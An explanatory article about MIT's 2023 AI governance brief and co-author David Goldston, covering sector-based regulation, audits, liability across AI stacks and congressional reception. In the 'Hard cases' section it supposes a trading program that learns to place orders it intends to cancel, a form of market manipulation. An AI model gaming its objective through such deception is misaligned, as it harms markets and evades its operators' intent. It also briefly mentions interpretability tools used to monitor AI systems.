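# David Goldston and MIT's 2023 framework for US AI governance

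## David Goldston and the MIT committee behind the framework

*A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (2023) is a nine-page policy brief by three officials of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): Dan Huttenlocher, dean of its college of computing; Asu Ozdaglar, the college's deputy dean; and David Goldston, then director of MIT's Washington office. They propose that the laws and agencies that already govern an activity, such as diagnosing a patient or hiring a worker, should also govern it when an AI system does the work. They suggest a new federal agency, with as narrow a scope as possible, to cover whatever existing laws and agencies do not, perhaps with an industry body doing much of the detailed work under federal supervision.

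The committee wanted to keep the US lead in AI while making sure that the technology does broad good and little damage. It thought the law in late 2023 left everyone in a "caveat emptor" (buyer beware) situation, in which it was unclear whether and how existing rules applied to AI, and companies had little reason to hold back a risky system or look for its faults. It proposed a mix of regulation and liability.

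Regulation works mostly in advance. A legislature passes a statute, an agency turns it into detailed rules, and a company that breaks the rules can face a penalty even if no harm follows. Liability is legal responsibility for harm that has happened, and courts usually decide it case by case. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, can demand evidence that software for reading chest scans works before a hospital buys it. If the software later misses a tumor and the patient sues, a court has to decide whether the hospital, the software company or neither must pay.

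Rules written in advance can become outdated as a technology changes. Courts can adapt, but companies may not know what they owe their customers until courts rule. Huttenlocher and colleagues describe this trade-off for their requirement that a provider declare an AI system's intended purpose before deployment. Agencies could define an adequate declaration, or courts could do so through case law, which Huttenlocher and colleagues expect to bring more ambiguity and risk but also more flexibility. They also see ways to combine regulation and liability. For example, a court might treat a company more severely if its system broke a regulation and nobody had carried out an appropriate audit, a structured examination of the system against stated objectives.

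American regulation also varies by subject. Congress has set up agencies for particular fields, such as the FDA for medical products and the Securities and Exchange Commission for the securities markets. States regulate some fields themselves, including the licensing of doctors. No federal agency regulates software in general, so a system that screens job applicants and one that suggests a diagnosis fall under different regulators and statutes. By contrast, European lawmakers in 2023 were trying to finish a law that assigned broad levels of risk to types of AI application, as MIT noted when it released the brief.

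### Goldston's career

Goldston's background is in politics and policy, not computer science. He earned a history degree from Cornell in 1978, completed the coursework for a doctorate in American history at the University of Pennsylvania, and began working on Capitol Hill in 1983, according to MIT News' 2017 announcement, *David Goldston to lead MIT Washington Office*. There he worked as press secretary, legislative director and committee aide for Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican congressman from upstate New York and a leading advocate in Congress for science and the environment.

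Boehlert became chairman of the House Committee on Science in January 2001, and Goldston took charge of its staff of 40. The committee had jurisdiction over most of the federal civilian research budget, according to the Department of Energy's biography *David J. Goldston*. It also had jurisdiction over the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the 2023 brief *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* names as a possible home for public standards on auditing AI.

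Goldston left the committee at the end of 2006, taught at Princeton and Harvard, and wrote a monthly column on science policy for the journal *Nature*. In July 2009, according to Georgetown University's *Dr. David Goldston, Energy Policy Scholar*, he joined the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large environmental group, as director of government affairs. From 2014 he also ran the group's Center for Policy Advocacy.

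Goldston began his MIT post on May 1, 2017. MIT had opened its Washington Office in 1991 to bring its researchers' findings to federal officials and to keep the campus informed of federal policy. Goldston told MIT News that the office "isn't narrowly lobbying for MIT" and that its wide range of issues was a large part of the job's appeal. But the office does look after the university's interests, which is relevant when reading the brief. Among other things, the brief recommends more federal money for public research on making AI beneficial, and MIT would be an obvious candidate to receive some of it.

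Sources differ on when Goldston left the post. He stepped down in February 2025 according to a letter from MIT's president to the university, *New vice president for government affairs* (Kornbluth, 2025), and an article in the student newspaper, *Karen Knutson appointed as Vice President for Government Affairs* (The Tech, 2025). The Keystone Policy Center's trustee biography, *David Goldston*, has him retiring in May 2025. Another biography titled *David Goldston*, from the environmental certification nonprofit Green Seal, has him in the job through April 2026, which cannot be right. Maria Zuber, MIT's presidential advisor for science and technology policy, oversaw the Washington staff during the search for a new head of government affairs and wrote the office's *Report to the President for year ended June 30, 2025*.

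Karen Knutson, previously a vice president for government affairs at the oil company Chevron, took over on November 1, 2025. Her title is vice president for government affairs, and her responsibilities include the Washington Office, according to MIT's *Karen Knutson*. MIT advertised that month for a director to work under her, in *Director, Washington DC Office*. The office has continued its work on AI. MIT scheduled a briefing for congressional staff on April 17, 2026, about how generative AI works and fails, with Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist who served on the committee behind the 2023 brief.

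Goldston is now a consulting senior advisor at the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities. He also teaches at Georgetown and sits on an advisory committee for the National Academies' climate program, according to the Keystone Policy Center.

### Goldston on science in government

Goldston's fullest argument about evidence and government concerns pollution, not AI. In *Data wrangling*, his *Nature* column of September 4, 2008, he argued against the idea that data are neutral and called "the data speak for themselves" one of the most misleading sentences in English. He pointed out that nobody measures pesticide levels in food without already suspecting that pesticides are a problem, so a judgment about what matters comes before the first measurement.

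Goldston also wrote in the column that politicians of both parties ask for more data, sometimes just to delay a decision, and then cut air and water sensors when budgets tighten. He thought publishing data could change how companies behave. Since 1987 the Toxic Release Inventory had required companies to report their yearly emissions of certain chemicals, and emissions had fallen substantially as firms tried to protect their reputations. But the Data Quality Act of 2000, which lets private parties challenge the accuracy of information the government publishes, had mostly served corporations disputing studies that raised alarms about their products.

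Around 2002, Goldston took part in long, closed negotiations between moderate and conservative Republican congressmen over a proposed Bureau of Environmental Statistics, which would have gathered and analyzed data. People would trust such a bureau's figures only if it were protected from political manipulation. The Bush administration rejected every proposal to make the bureau independent, arguing that the heads of all major agencies should answer to the president, and the plan was abandoned.

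Fifteen years after the column, Huttenlocher and colleagues wrote in a similar spirit about audits of AI systems. They want each audit to be based on a statement of what it is meant to find out and which data it will use, because an audit can easily hide a real problem or suggest a false one. The resemblance suggests that Goldston may have drafted the passage, but it has three authors and nothing on record shows who wrote it.

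Goldston had sounded more cheerful about Washington while he still worked there. In July 2005 Robert Palmer, the science committee's Democratic staff director from 1993 to 2004, published *Science Policy* in Ogmius, a newsletter of the University of Colorado's science policy center. Palmer argued that partisanship had driven serious debate about science out of Congress. He wrote that the Republican majority held almost no hearings on a Republican administration, and that significant environmental policy now came through executive orders or riders to spending bills. Ogmius published Goldston's reply, "Science Policy: The Year Ahead", in 2006. Its editors called the reply upbeat and said it highlighted congressional interest in energy technology, fine-particle pollution, risk assessment and the balance between science and security. Goldston's story about the statistics bureau, which he told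 only after leaving the committee, fits Palmer's complaint about closed doors fairly well, although that fight was among Republicans.

In 2009 Goldston was project director of a study of the boundary between science and policy for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The conclusions were those of a thirteen-member panel, which the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Science For Policy Project Interim Report* (2009) lists separately from Goldston. The panel included academics and people from ExxonMobil, DuPont and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Boehlert was co-chair with Donald Kennedy, a former editor of the journal *Science*. One member, the law professor Wendy Wagner, recalled that everyone had to make concessions to finish the report (Wagner (2009), in *A New Look at Science in Regulatory Policy*), so it cannot be taken as a statement of any one person's views, least of all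 Goldston's.

The panel started from a problem described in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Science for Policy Project* (2009). Officials claim that science drove or even required a regulation, and opponents respond by attacking the science. This can stall needed rules and let dubious ones pass, while the real disagreement, which may be about cost or fairness, stays hidden. "Science can inform some policy choices, but it can't determine them," the panel wrote (quoted in Viadero, 2009, *Science and Policy Shouldn't Mix, Panel Says*). On this view, how many people a pollutant makes ill at a given dose is a scientific question, but how much a country should spend to prevent those illnesses is a policy question that more data will not answer.

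The panel wanted the White House and federal agencies to mark that line explicitly when they write regulations. It also recommended that agencies appoint only people with relevant scientific expertise to their scientific advisory committees and disclose more about the process, according to the press release that panel member Roger Pielke Jr. posted on his blog (Pielke 2009).

In Goldston's column, that line looks harder to draw than it does in the panel's slogan. If the choice of what to measure reflects a judgment about what matters, then the scientific half includes some policy before any committee meets. But he kept a version of the distinction, writing that deciding a problem exists differs from deciding what to do about it.

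### How the brief came about

Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston circulated a first draft on September 26, 2023, and finished the current version on November 28. MIT (2023) released it on December 11 as the main paper in a set.

The three authors assembled an ad hoc committee of thirteen to guide them. Jacob Andreas, Yoon Kim and Antonio Torralba came from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell held a post in AI and decision-making. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor are economists, Adam Berinsky is a political scientist, and Cynthia Breazeal is a professor of media arts and sciences who was then dean for digital learning. Four others taught at MIT's business school: Simon Johnson (entrepreneurship), Manish Raghavan (information technology), David Rand (management and cognitive science) and Luis Videgaray, a senior lecturer. Sendhil Mullainathan,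 who works on computation and behavioral science, was at the University of Chicago. The committee covered a wide range of fields for a paper on technology policy, but no member had a title in law, a noticeable gap because the brief leaves much to courts and contracts.

Nine of the thirteen also wrote companion briefs, listed on MIT's *AI Policy Briefs*. Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell covered large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson asked whether AI could assist workers instead of replacing them. Berinsky and Rand, with Chloe Wittenberg and Ziv Epstein, drew on experiments with media audiences to assess ways of labeling AI-generated content. Goldston wrote one brief, *How Policy Can Help Ensure the Proper Use of AI in K-12 Education*, with Breazeal, Daniella DiPaola, Andrés Salazar-Gómez, Hal Abelson and Eric Klopfer.

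### What Goldston has said about AI

Goldston appears to have made few public statements on AI, and the clearest are two comments in MIT's release. Explaining why the university should weigh in, he said that MIT has expertise and that, because its researchers help create the technology that raises these issues, "we feel an obligation to help address them." He also said the committee was not "antitechnology or trying to stifle AI" but held that AI needs governance and oversight, which he called "part of doing this properly."

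Neither comment deals with how the framework would work. In the same release, Huttenlocher explained why the framework starts from activities that society already regulates, and argued for an industry body under government oversight. Ozdaglar discussed the responsibility of companies whose models underlie other companies' products. Goldston may have shaped any of these ideas, and as a former committee staff director he probably had views on which agencies could carry them out, but the record doesn't show either.

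Goldston also appealed to the committee's authority: "These are people who know this technology, and they're saying that AI needs oversight." Under the 2009 panel's distinction, knowing how language models work qualifies someone to say how they fail, but whether those failures call for new law is a policy question, on which a computer scientist has no special standing. The committee also included economists and a political scientist, which partly answers this objection. Huttenlocher said that good governance would need people who think about social systems and technology together.

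In the brief, Huttenlocher and colleagues do not separate scientific claims from policy judgments, a distinction the panel asked agencies to make. They list as principles both that accurate and understandable automated explanations of an AI system's output are not currently possible and may never be, and that the first step in governing AI should be to apply current regulations to it as far as possible. Researchers can test the first claim and may one day disprove it, while agreement with the second depends largely on how much one trusts the FDA and its counterparts to learn about AI quickly enough.

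## Applying existing laws and agencies to AI

The brief's main argument is that the same law should apply to an activity whatever technology people use for it. Under the rule Huttenlocher and colleagues propose, an employer who may not reject applicants because of their race may not use software that does so either. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, would usually enforce the law in both cases.

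The argument is partly practical. Over many decades, legislators have identified activities they consider risky enough to regulate, including healthcare, law and finance. Applying the rules for those activities to AI would cover many of its riskier uses without requiring a new list. It would also stop companies from escaping rules on human decisions by handing those decisions to machines. Huttenlocher and colleagues want the same principle to apply to governments that use AI in policing, setting bail or hiring.

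Few people would defend using AI to get around the law, but existing rules may not cover the right activities, because legislators wrote them for people working at human speed and cost. Huttenlocher told MIT that the committee saw existing rules as the practical place to start but was "not saying that's sufficient".

### What the approach requires

An agency can't tell which rules apply to an AI system until it knows what the system is for. For example, an image-recognition model falls within the FDA's remit if it is used to look for skin cancer, but not if it is used to sort holiday photographs. Huttenlocher and colleagues therefore want every provider of an AI system or component to declare its intended purpose. This works less well for general-purpose AI, because providers can't list every use.

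If courts rather than agencies decide what counts as an adequate declaration, buyers must know enough to make effective demands and be able to enforce their contracts. A large hospital chain could probably manage that, but a two-doctor clinic might not. Huttenlocher and colleagues also suggest that states try different approaches in the fields they regulate.

Regulators also need to know what counts as AI. Huttenlocher and colleagues would define it by what it does, as "any technology for making decisions or recommendations, or for generating content". They avoid terms such as "large language model" because these are hard to define and may become obsolete. But their definition is wide enough to cover a spreadsheet that scores loan applicants, or a digital camera, which generates images. This does little harm where existing law applies anyway, as lending law does to loan decisions. It would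 matter more for the new duties in the brief, such as declaring a purpose or labeling AI-made images, because legislators would have to exempt many ordinary products.

Finally, agencies that regulate a single field need people who understand AI. The brief has little detail on this. Huttenlocher and colleagues write that these agencies may have to develop some expertise, and that technical staff at a new AI agency could advise them.

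### A diagnosis tool under the FDA

Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and suggests likely diseases to a radiologist. Federal law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing disease, so the FDA regulates the software. The company has to state what the software is for, such as finding signs of pneumonia in adults. The FDA can look at the company's advertising to decide whether the company intends a broader use.

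The FDA then sorts the product into one of three classes by risk. The company usually has to show that a moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices need direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Once the product is on sale, the company must report deaths and serious injuries that the software may have contributed to.

Every step, including the declaration of purpose, uses law that predates the brief. By January 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices through its established procedures, which is good evidence that an old statute can cover a new technology, at least when the software has a narrow job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a similar hypothetical product, MedScan AI, and also concludes that the FDA governs it in the United States. Binding US rules on AI come from particular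 sectors and from states.

Existing rules are harder to apply to generative AI, because it can produce new text or images in answer to almost any question. On August 18, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's two measures of risk are how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The X-ray tool would score low on independence, because a radiologist checks its suggestions, but high on harm, because a missed tumor could be fatal. Software that ordered treatment by itself would score high on both.

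PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reported that the FDA is also considering whether some of these devices should have to show competence in their clinical tasks. This is close to the brief's idea of judging AI by the standards for people, but the brief is ambiguous about who should govern the AI. Huttenlocher and colleagues want the body that governs people in a field to govern AI there. For diagnosis, that would mean the state medical boards that license doctors, but the brief names the FDA, which oversees doctors' instruments.

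The two readings are compatible as long as software assists a doctor, since the FDA can check the tool and the state board can discipline the doctor. If software replaces the doctor, either the FDA has to judge professional competence or state boards have to examine software. Some legal experts already question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and they expect confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

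The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that, as of November, the agency had not yet issued the policy. So an existing agency could take up the problem without waiting for Congress, but the FDA was still collecting opinions nearly three years after the brief.

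### Hard cases

Many laws apply only to people who act with a particular intent. Huttenlocher and colleagues note that AI does not currently have intentions, although its developers and users may, and they leave the problem open. For example, US commodities law bans traders from faking demand by placing an order that they intend to cancel before anyone accepts it. A trading program trained only to make money could learn to do this without anyone intending it. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the people who built or ran the program intended this, when they may not have known about it.

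Rules about outcomes avoid this difficulty and suit software well. Under federal civil rights law, an employer can be liable for a hiring test that disproportionately screens out one group without a good business reason, regardless of intent. But applying existing law to AI means accepting how the current administration enforces it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so an applicant may have to sue over biased software without government help.

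The approach also has problems where AI can do things that people can't, which Ozdaglar calls "human plus" issues, according to MIT. A police officer may follow a suspect down a public street without a warrant, and until recently the cost of officers limited how often that happened. Cameras with face recognition could track everyone, and applying the same rule to software as to officers would allow it.

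Huttenlocher and colleagues accept this, and want AI to face stricter rules than people do for surveillance and for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of actual people or places. They would also require AI-made images to carry visible labels and watermarks that machines can detect. Courts and Congress have made some similar changes, before and since, where existing rules weren't enough. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for a person's past phone-location records, partly because such tracking is so cheap and thorough. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

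Some activities have no regulator. People don't need a license to be someone's friend, for example, so an AI companion that harms a teenager has no regulated human counterpart. Consumer protection law may still apply if the company deceived its customers. The brief suggests a possible new agency for cases that existing laws and agencies don't cover.

### Audits and explanations

A declared purpose achieves little unless someone checks the system against it. Huttenlocher and colleagues suggest that governments might require audits for higher-risk uses, or that customers might demand or conduct them. An audit before deployment can catch a fault before it hurts anyone, but the test data may differ from the data the system handles in use. Their example is a hiring system tested on a mix of candidates that differs from the people who later apply. Similarly, X-ray software could do well on images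 from a teaching hospital and badly on images from a rural clinic's older machine.

An audit after deployment can use real cases, but the auditor may need confidential information, such as patient records or personnel files. Someone then has to decide who may see it and who is responsible for a leak. Audits before and after deployment don't replace each other, and it would make sense to require both for a diagnosis tool.

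Auditors also need public standards, or they could choose tests that produce the result they want. Huttenlocher and colleagues offer two models, which differ more than the brief suggests. One is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. It writes standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The other is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no such power over people who ignore its advice. NIST's general AI risk framework of January 2023 and its generative AI profile of July 2024 are both voluntary, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters, and those auditors will need standards too.

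AI systems would be easier to audit if they could explain their outputs. Huttenlocher and colleagues thought this impossible in 2023, so they asked instead for interpretability, meaning some sense of which factors influenced a recommendation or which data an answer drew on. The X-ray tool, for instance, might highlight the patch of lung that most influenced its suggestion without showing why it identified pneumonia there. They would encourage interpretability through stricter requirements or heavier liability for systems that are hard to interpret, and leave the choice of method open.

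Their caution has held up fairly well. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic was shifting from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult to get. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now uses tools that do this to monitor its systems, though the team doesn't yet trust them as a main line of defense.

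Under existing law, for example, lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. If nobody can say accurately why a model turned an applicant down, the lender can't lawfully rely on the model for that decision, however good its predictions are.

### The European alternative

The European Union's AI Act, which Huttenlocher and colleagues contrast with their own approach, came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets common duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

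The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Under the proposal, they could start as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

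The EU's AI Act also relies partly on existing laws and regulators. It classes AI in medical devices as high-risk largely where EU device law already requires an outside review, and it leaves much of the supervision of banks' AI to financial regulators. The main difference is that the Act has a common list of high-risk uses. Hiring and credit-scoring tools therefore face the same basic duties in the EU, while in the United States their duties depend on the strength of employment and lending law. The American approach requires no agreement on a list and keeps up with changes in each field's law, but it also keeps that law's gaps.

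### Objections

One objection is that existing agencies don't have the staff. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, which the brief's clearest example depends on. A defender of the brief could reply that a new AI agency would need the same scarce experts, and that existing agencies already know their fields. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a single AI regulator, but it doesn't solve the loss of staff at existing agencies.

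Another worry is that some sectors get too little attention. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. They used an AI model to classify how thoroughly each document covered 14 sectors and 24 risks, and compared the results with 272 experts' ratings of each sector's vulnerability. Finance and healthcare, which the experts rated as highly vulnerable, got less coverage than public administration or national security.

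For each risk, Hung and colleagues converted each sector's vulnerability rating from a five-point scale to a number between 0 and 1. They then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mentioned the sector. For example, a rating of 4 becomes 0.75, and if 30% of the documents mention the sector, the difference is 0.45. This method makes most differences positive, so they are useful only for ranking sectors against each other.

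The finding is weaker evidence against the brief than it may seem. Hung and colleagues point out that the collection of documents mostly leaves out general laws not written for AI. Huttenlocher and colleagues rely on those laws. If medical device law already covers diagnostic software, Congress has less need to write a special bill about it. A better test would be whether any agency could act on particular harms in finance and healthcare.

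The courts pose a more serious problem for the brief's proposal that agencies apply old statutes to AI. For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, seven months after the final version of the brief, and judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means. In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on the change when it struck down rules that applied an old statute to internet providers by treating them as telecommunications carriers.

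The FDA doesn't need courts to defer to its interpretation when a statute plainly covers an activity, as medical device law covers diagnostic software. Congress can also give an agency explicit discretion, and a new AI agency would be subject to the same courts. But an agency that stretches an old statute, perhaps to test software as if it were a doctor, is more likely to lose in court than it was in 2023, when the framework was written.

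### Reception in Washington

Congress has since produced several documents that resemble the brief. In May 2024, the four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, after holding nine forums with more than 150 experts. They wrote that existing laws "need to consistently and effectively apply to AI systems", and asked committees to look for gaps and ensure that regulators can get the information they need. They added that an opaque system may be unacceptable where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. They also supported developing standards for commercial AI audits. But for the broader risks of AI, they favored rules based on a system's capabilities, whereas the brief starts from the activity AI is used for.

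The House's bipartisan AI task force reached a similar position that December. According to Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024), its report called for enforcing existing laws just as Congress was preparing a stopgap budget that would leave key technology agencies underfunded. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican co-chair, said regulators were already doing the job and needed tools and resources, including money. The Hill reported that he also rejected "a brand new bureaucracy and a universal licensing requirement". Huttenlocher and colleagues were more open to a new agency, but they wanted a narrow one.

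In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would create federal rules for developing the most capable models and, for three years, block some state laws on their development. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan said that states would still regulate how people deploy and use AI, for example in housing, hiring, healthcare and credit, and that general consumer protection and civil rights laws would stay in force.

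This keeps existing law for the activities where the brief would apply it and adds federal rules for the underlying models. Trahan also wants to raise the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, from $15 million to $100 million. Lawmakers including Ted Lieu, the Democrat who had led the House task force with Obernolte, soon objected that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

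None of this shows that the brief influenced Congress. The Senate roadmap doesn't mention it, and no congressional or agency document appears to cite it. Its ideas could have reached senators through Daron Acemoglu, a member of the MIT committee who attended the Senate forum on the workforce on November 1, 2023, or through MIT's former president Rafael Reif, who attended the one on innovation a week earlier. But attendance alone doesn't show that either man shaped the roadmap.

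The trade magazine Machine Design summarized the brief in its *AI Policy Resource*, and James (2024), in *A framework for US AI Governance*, listed it on an online resource site.

The basic idea also predated the brief. In April 2023, five months before the brief's first draft, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and two other agencies jointly declared that their existing powers covered automated systems. *Enabling Principles for AI Governance*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists a later joint statement, from April 2024, among federal policies and also calls one-size-fits-all regulation implausible. Congress could easily have got the idea from the agencies.

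## Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm

A court that finds a hiring decision illegal may still have to work out which company should pay. The employer may have bought its screening software from a vendor that built it on another company's language model. Huttenlocher and colleagues call this arrangement an AI stack, a set of AI systems built on one another that together deliver a service.

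"A Framework for U.S. AI Governance" argues that the provider and user of a finished AI service should be primarily responsible for how it works. In hiring, for example, these are the software vendor and the employer. The provider of a component, such as the developer of the language model, may share responsibility if the component doesn't perform as promised. Co-author Asu Ozdaglar told MIT that the underlying models "should not be completely left out of consideration".

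Because a developer that has promised nothing about hiring cannot be held to a promise about it, Huttenlocher and colleagues advise companies that build on general-purpose AI to ask how the model would handle their particular task and to request enforceable guarantees that it will perform as stated. As with declared purposes, the law has to let customers enforce the guarantees they negotiate.

Bargaining power may be a bigger obstacle. Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that only a few companies supply the models that everyone else builds on. A small vendor will probably have to accept their standard terms. The rule also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

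### The "fork in the toaster" test

Sometimes the user is to blame. Someone who sticks a fork in a toaster can't reasonably blame the manufacturer, and Huttenlocher and colleagues want the law to make clear which uses of AI are the user's responsibility in the same way. This requires providers to spell out the proper uses and follow best practice in building guardrails against others. Users also have to understand broadly what AI can and can't do, just as the person with the fork is to blame only because the dangers of electricity are widely known.

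Under the MIT framework, the provider is responsible in most cases unless it shows both that the user should have known the use was irresponsible and that the provider could not have foreseen or prevented it. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, whereas in an ordinary negligence suit the injured person has to prove that the defendant was careless.

Read strictly, the default wouldn't protect even a toaster manufacturer, which can easily foresee that some people will stick forks in its toasters. Huttenlocher and colleagues presumably meant to excuse a provider that had taken sensible precautions, but they didn't write that. The difference matters because many misuses of AI are well known. For example, any chatbot company can foresee that some lawyers will file its output in court without checking it.

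A common economic argument for making providers responsible by default is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, apply this to a system that gives false but plausible medical information. The developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the company offering it could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the answer. They suggest that developers and the companies deploying their models may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, such as invented facts, while users may be the right target for deliberate misuse. They acknowledge that people will disagree about who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost.

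People also disagree about what users ought to know. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defenses that users can check the summaries themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. American courts needn't follow the ruling, but by its reasoning, users' vague awareness that AI makes mistakes wouldn't be enough to shift the blame to them.

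### A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants

Suppose a hospital uses screening software to fill nursing jobs. The vendor built the software on a general-purpose model, and it rejects many qualified nurses. Under the brief's rule, responsibility depends on what went wrong:

- **The vendor set it up badly.** The vendor instructed the model to mark down gaps in employment, which often result from illness or childbirth. The model did as instructed, so the vendor and the hospital are responsible.
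- **The model failed.** The developer guaranteed that the model could read foreign nursing certificates, but it misread them. The developer shares responsibility. Without the guarantee, the vendor would have a much weaker claim against it.
- **The parts didn't work together.** The model summarizes each application accurately, but the vendor's scoring formula favors long summaries. Nobody broke a promise about a component, so the vendor and the hospital are still responsible. Huttenlocher and colleagues recommend auditing the whole stack for this reason.
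- **The hospital misused it.** The hospital used the tool to choose surgeons, despite a clear warning. The vendor would still have to show that it couldn't have foreseen or prevented this, which would be hard if it could simply have blocked other job titles. It would have a better case if the hospital had entered a false job title to get around such a block.

The rejected nurses have no contract with any of these companies. Guarantees may determine how the companies divide the costs, but the nurses first need someone they can sue.

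A case against the software company Workday is testing whether a vendor can be held responsible for harm caused by its AI system. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023, alleging that employers using Workday's platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he hadn't alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. That July it let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

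Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interviews. She cited a rejection email that Mobley received at 1:55 a.m. She wrote that an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination law (quoted in O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*).

In June 2026, Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses signs of disability, including employment gaps, to flag applicants. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology evaluates only job qualifications. Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its tools. Employers can also be liable.

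These rulings let the claims go ahead without deciding whether the software discriminates. They fit the brief's view that the vendor and the employer should be held responsible first. But they depend on employers having delegated decisions to the vendor, so they would be harder to use against a model developer that had no dealings with the employer.

### Duties for general-purpose AI

Since the provider of a general-purpose model can't list every use, Huttenlocher and colleagues suggest that the government require it to disclose whether certain uses, such as giving medical advice, are intended, and to have guardrails against unintended ones. If hiring were one of those uses, the developer of the model in the nursing tool would have to say whether it intended the model for hiring. The vendor could rely on that disclosure if the developer said yes; otherwise, the developer would have to discourage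 the use. This would make it harder for developers to avoid responsibility by making no promises.

Legislatures or courts could also impose heavier liability on providers for harmful uses they could reasonably have foreseen but neither prevented with guardrails nor adequately warned users about. A warning would be adequate only if users were likely to see and heed it, so pages of small print wouldn't count.

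The brief bases its approach to monitoring AI after release on the drug industry, where companies often have to monitor the effects of medicines already on sale. The government could specify which problems AI providers must look for, report and fix. This would matter most if systems gained new abilities through use as well as through updates. The government could also require a pilot before wide release, but Huttenlocher and colleagues don't specify how long a pilot should last or what result should stop a release.

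These duties fit poorly in a framework built on declared purposes. Wang and colleagues explain why by comparing general-purpose models with systems built for one task. The developer of a task-specific system can set aside some cases with known outcomes, run the system on them and count its errors, and other people can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, so developers test broad abilities, often with questions that don't resemble real work. The results can also change when another company alters the model's instructions or fine-tunes it by training it further on the company's own data. A pilot of the model alone could easily miss a fault that appears only in the nursing tool.

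Product liability law's component parts doctrine generally protects the supplier of a sound part unless the supplier took a substantial role in building it into the product. Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether a component performed as promised. An investigator can take a brake off a car and inspect it, but Wang and colleagues argue that once a vendor has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the vendor's contribution from the developer's.

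A contract could partly solve this by specifying a test in advance, such as measuring the unmodified model's error rate on 1,000 sample applications. The test would show whether the developer had kept its promise, but not whether a broken promise caused a particular nurse to be rejected.

Foreseeability is another difficulty, because courts usually limit liability to harm the defendant could have foreseen. They have also been reluctant to hold the makers of general tools liable for how people use them. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes people plan by phone. Many uses of a general-purpose model are similarly hard to predict, though its use in hiring is predictable. Wang and colleagues oppose exempting developers, who keep control over important parts of their systems.

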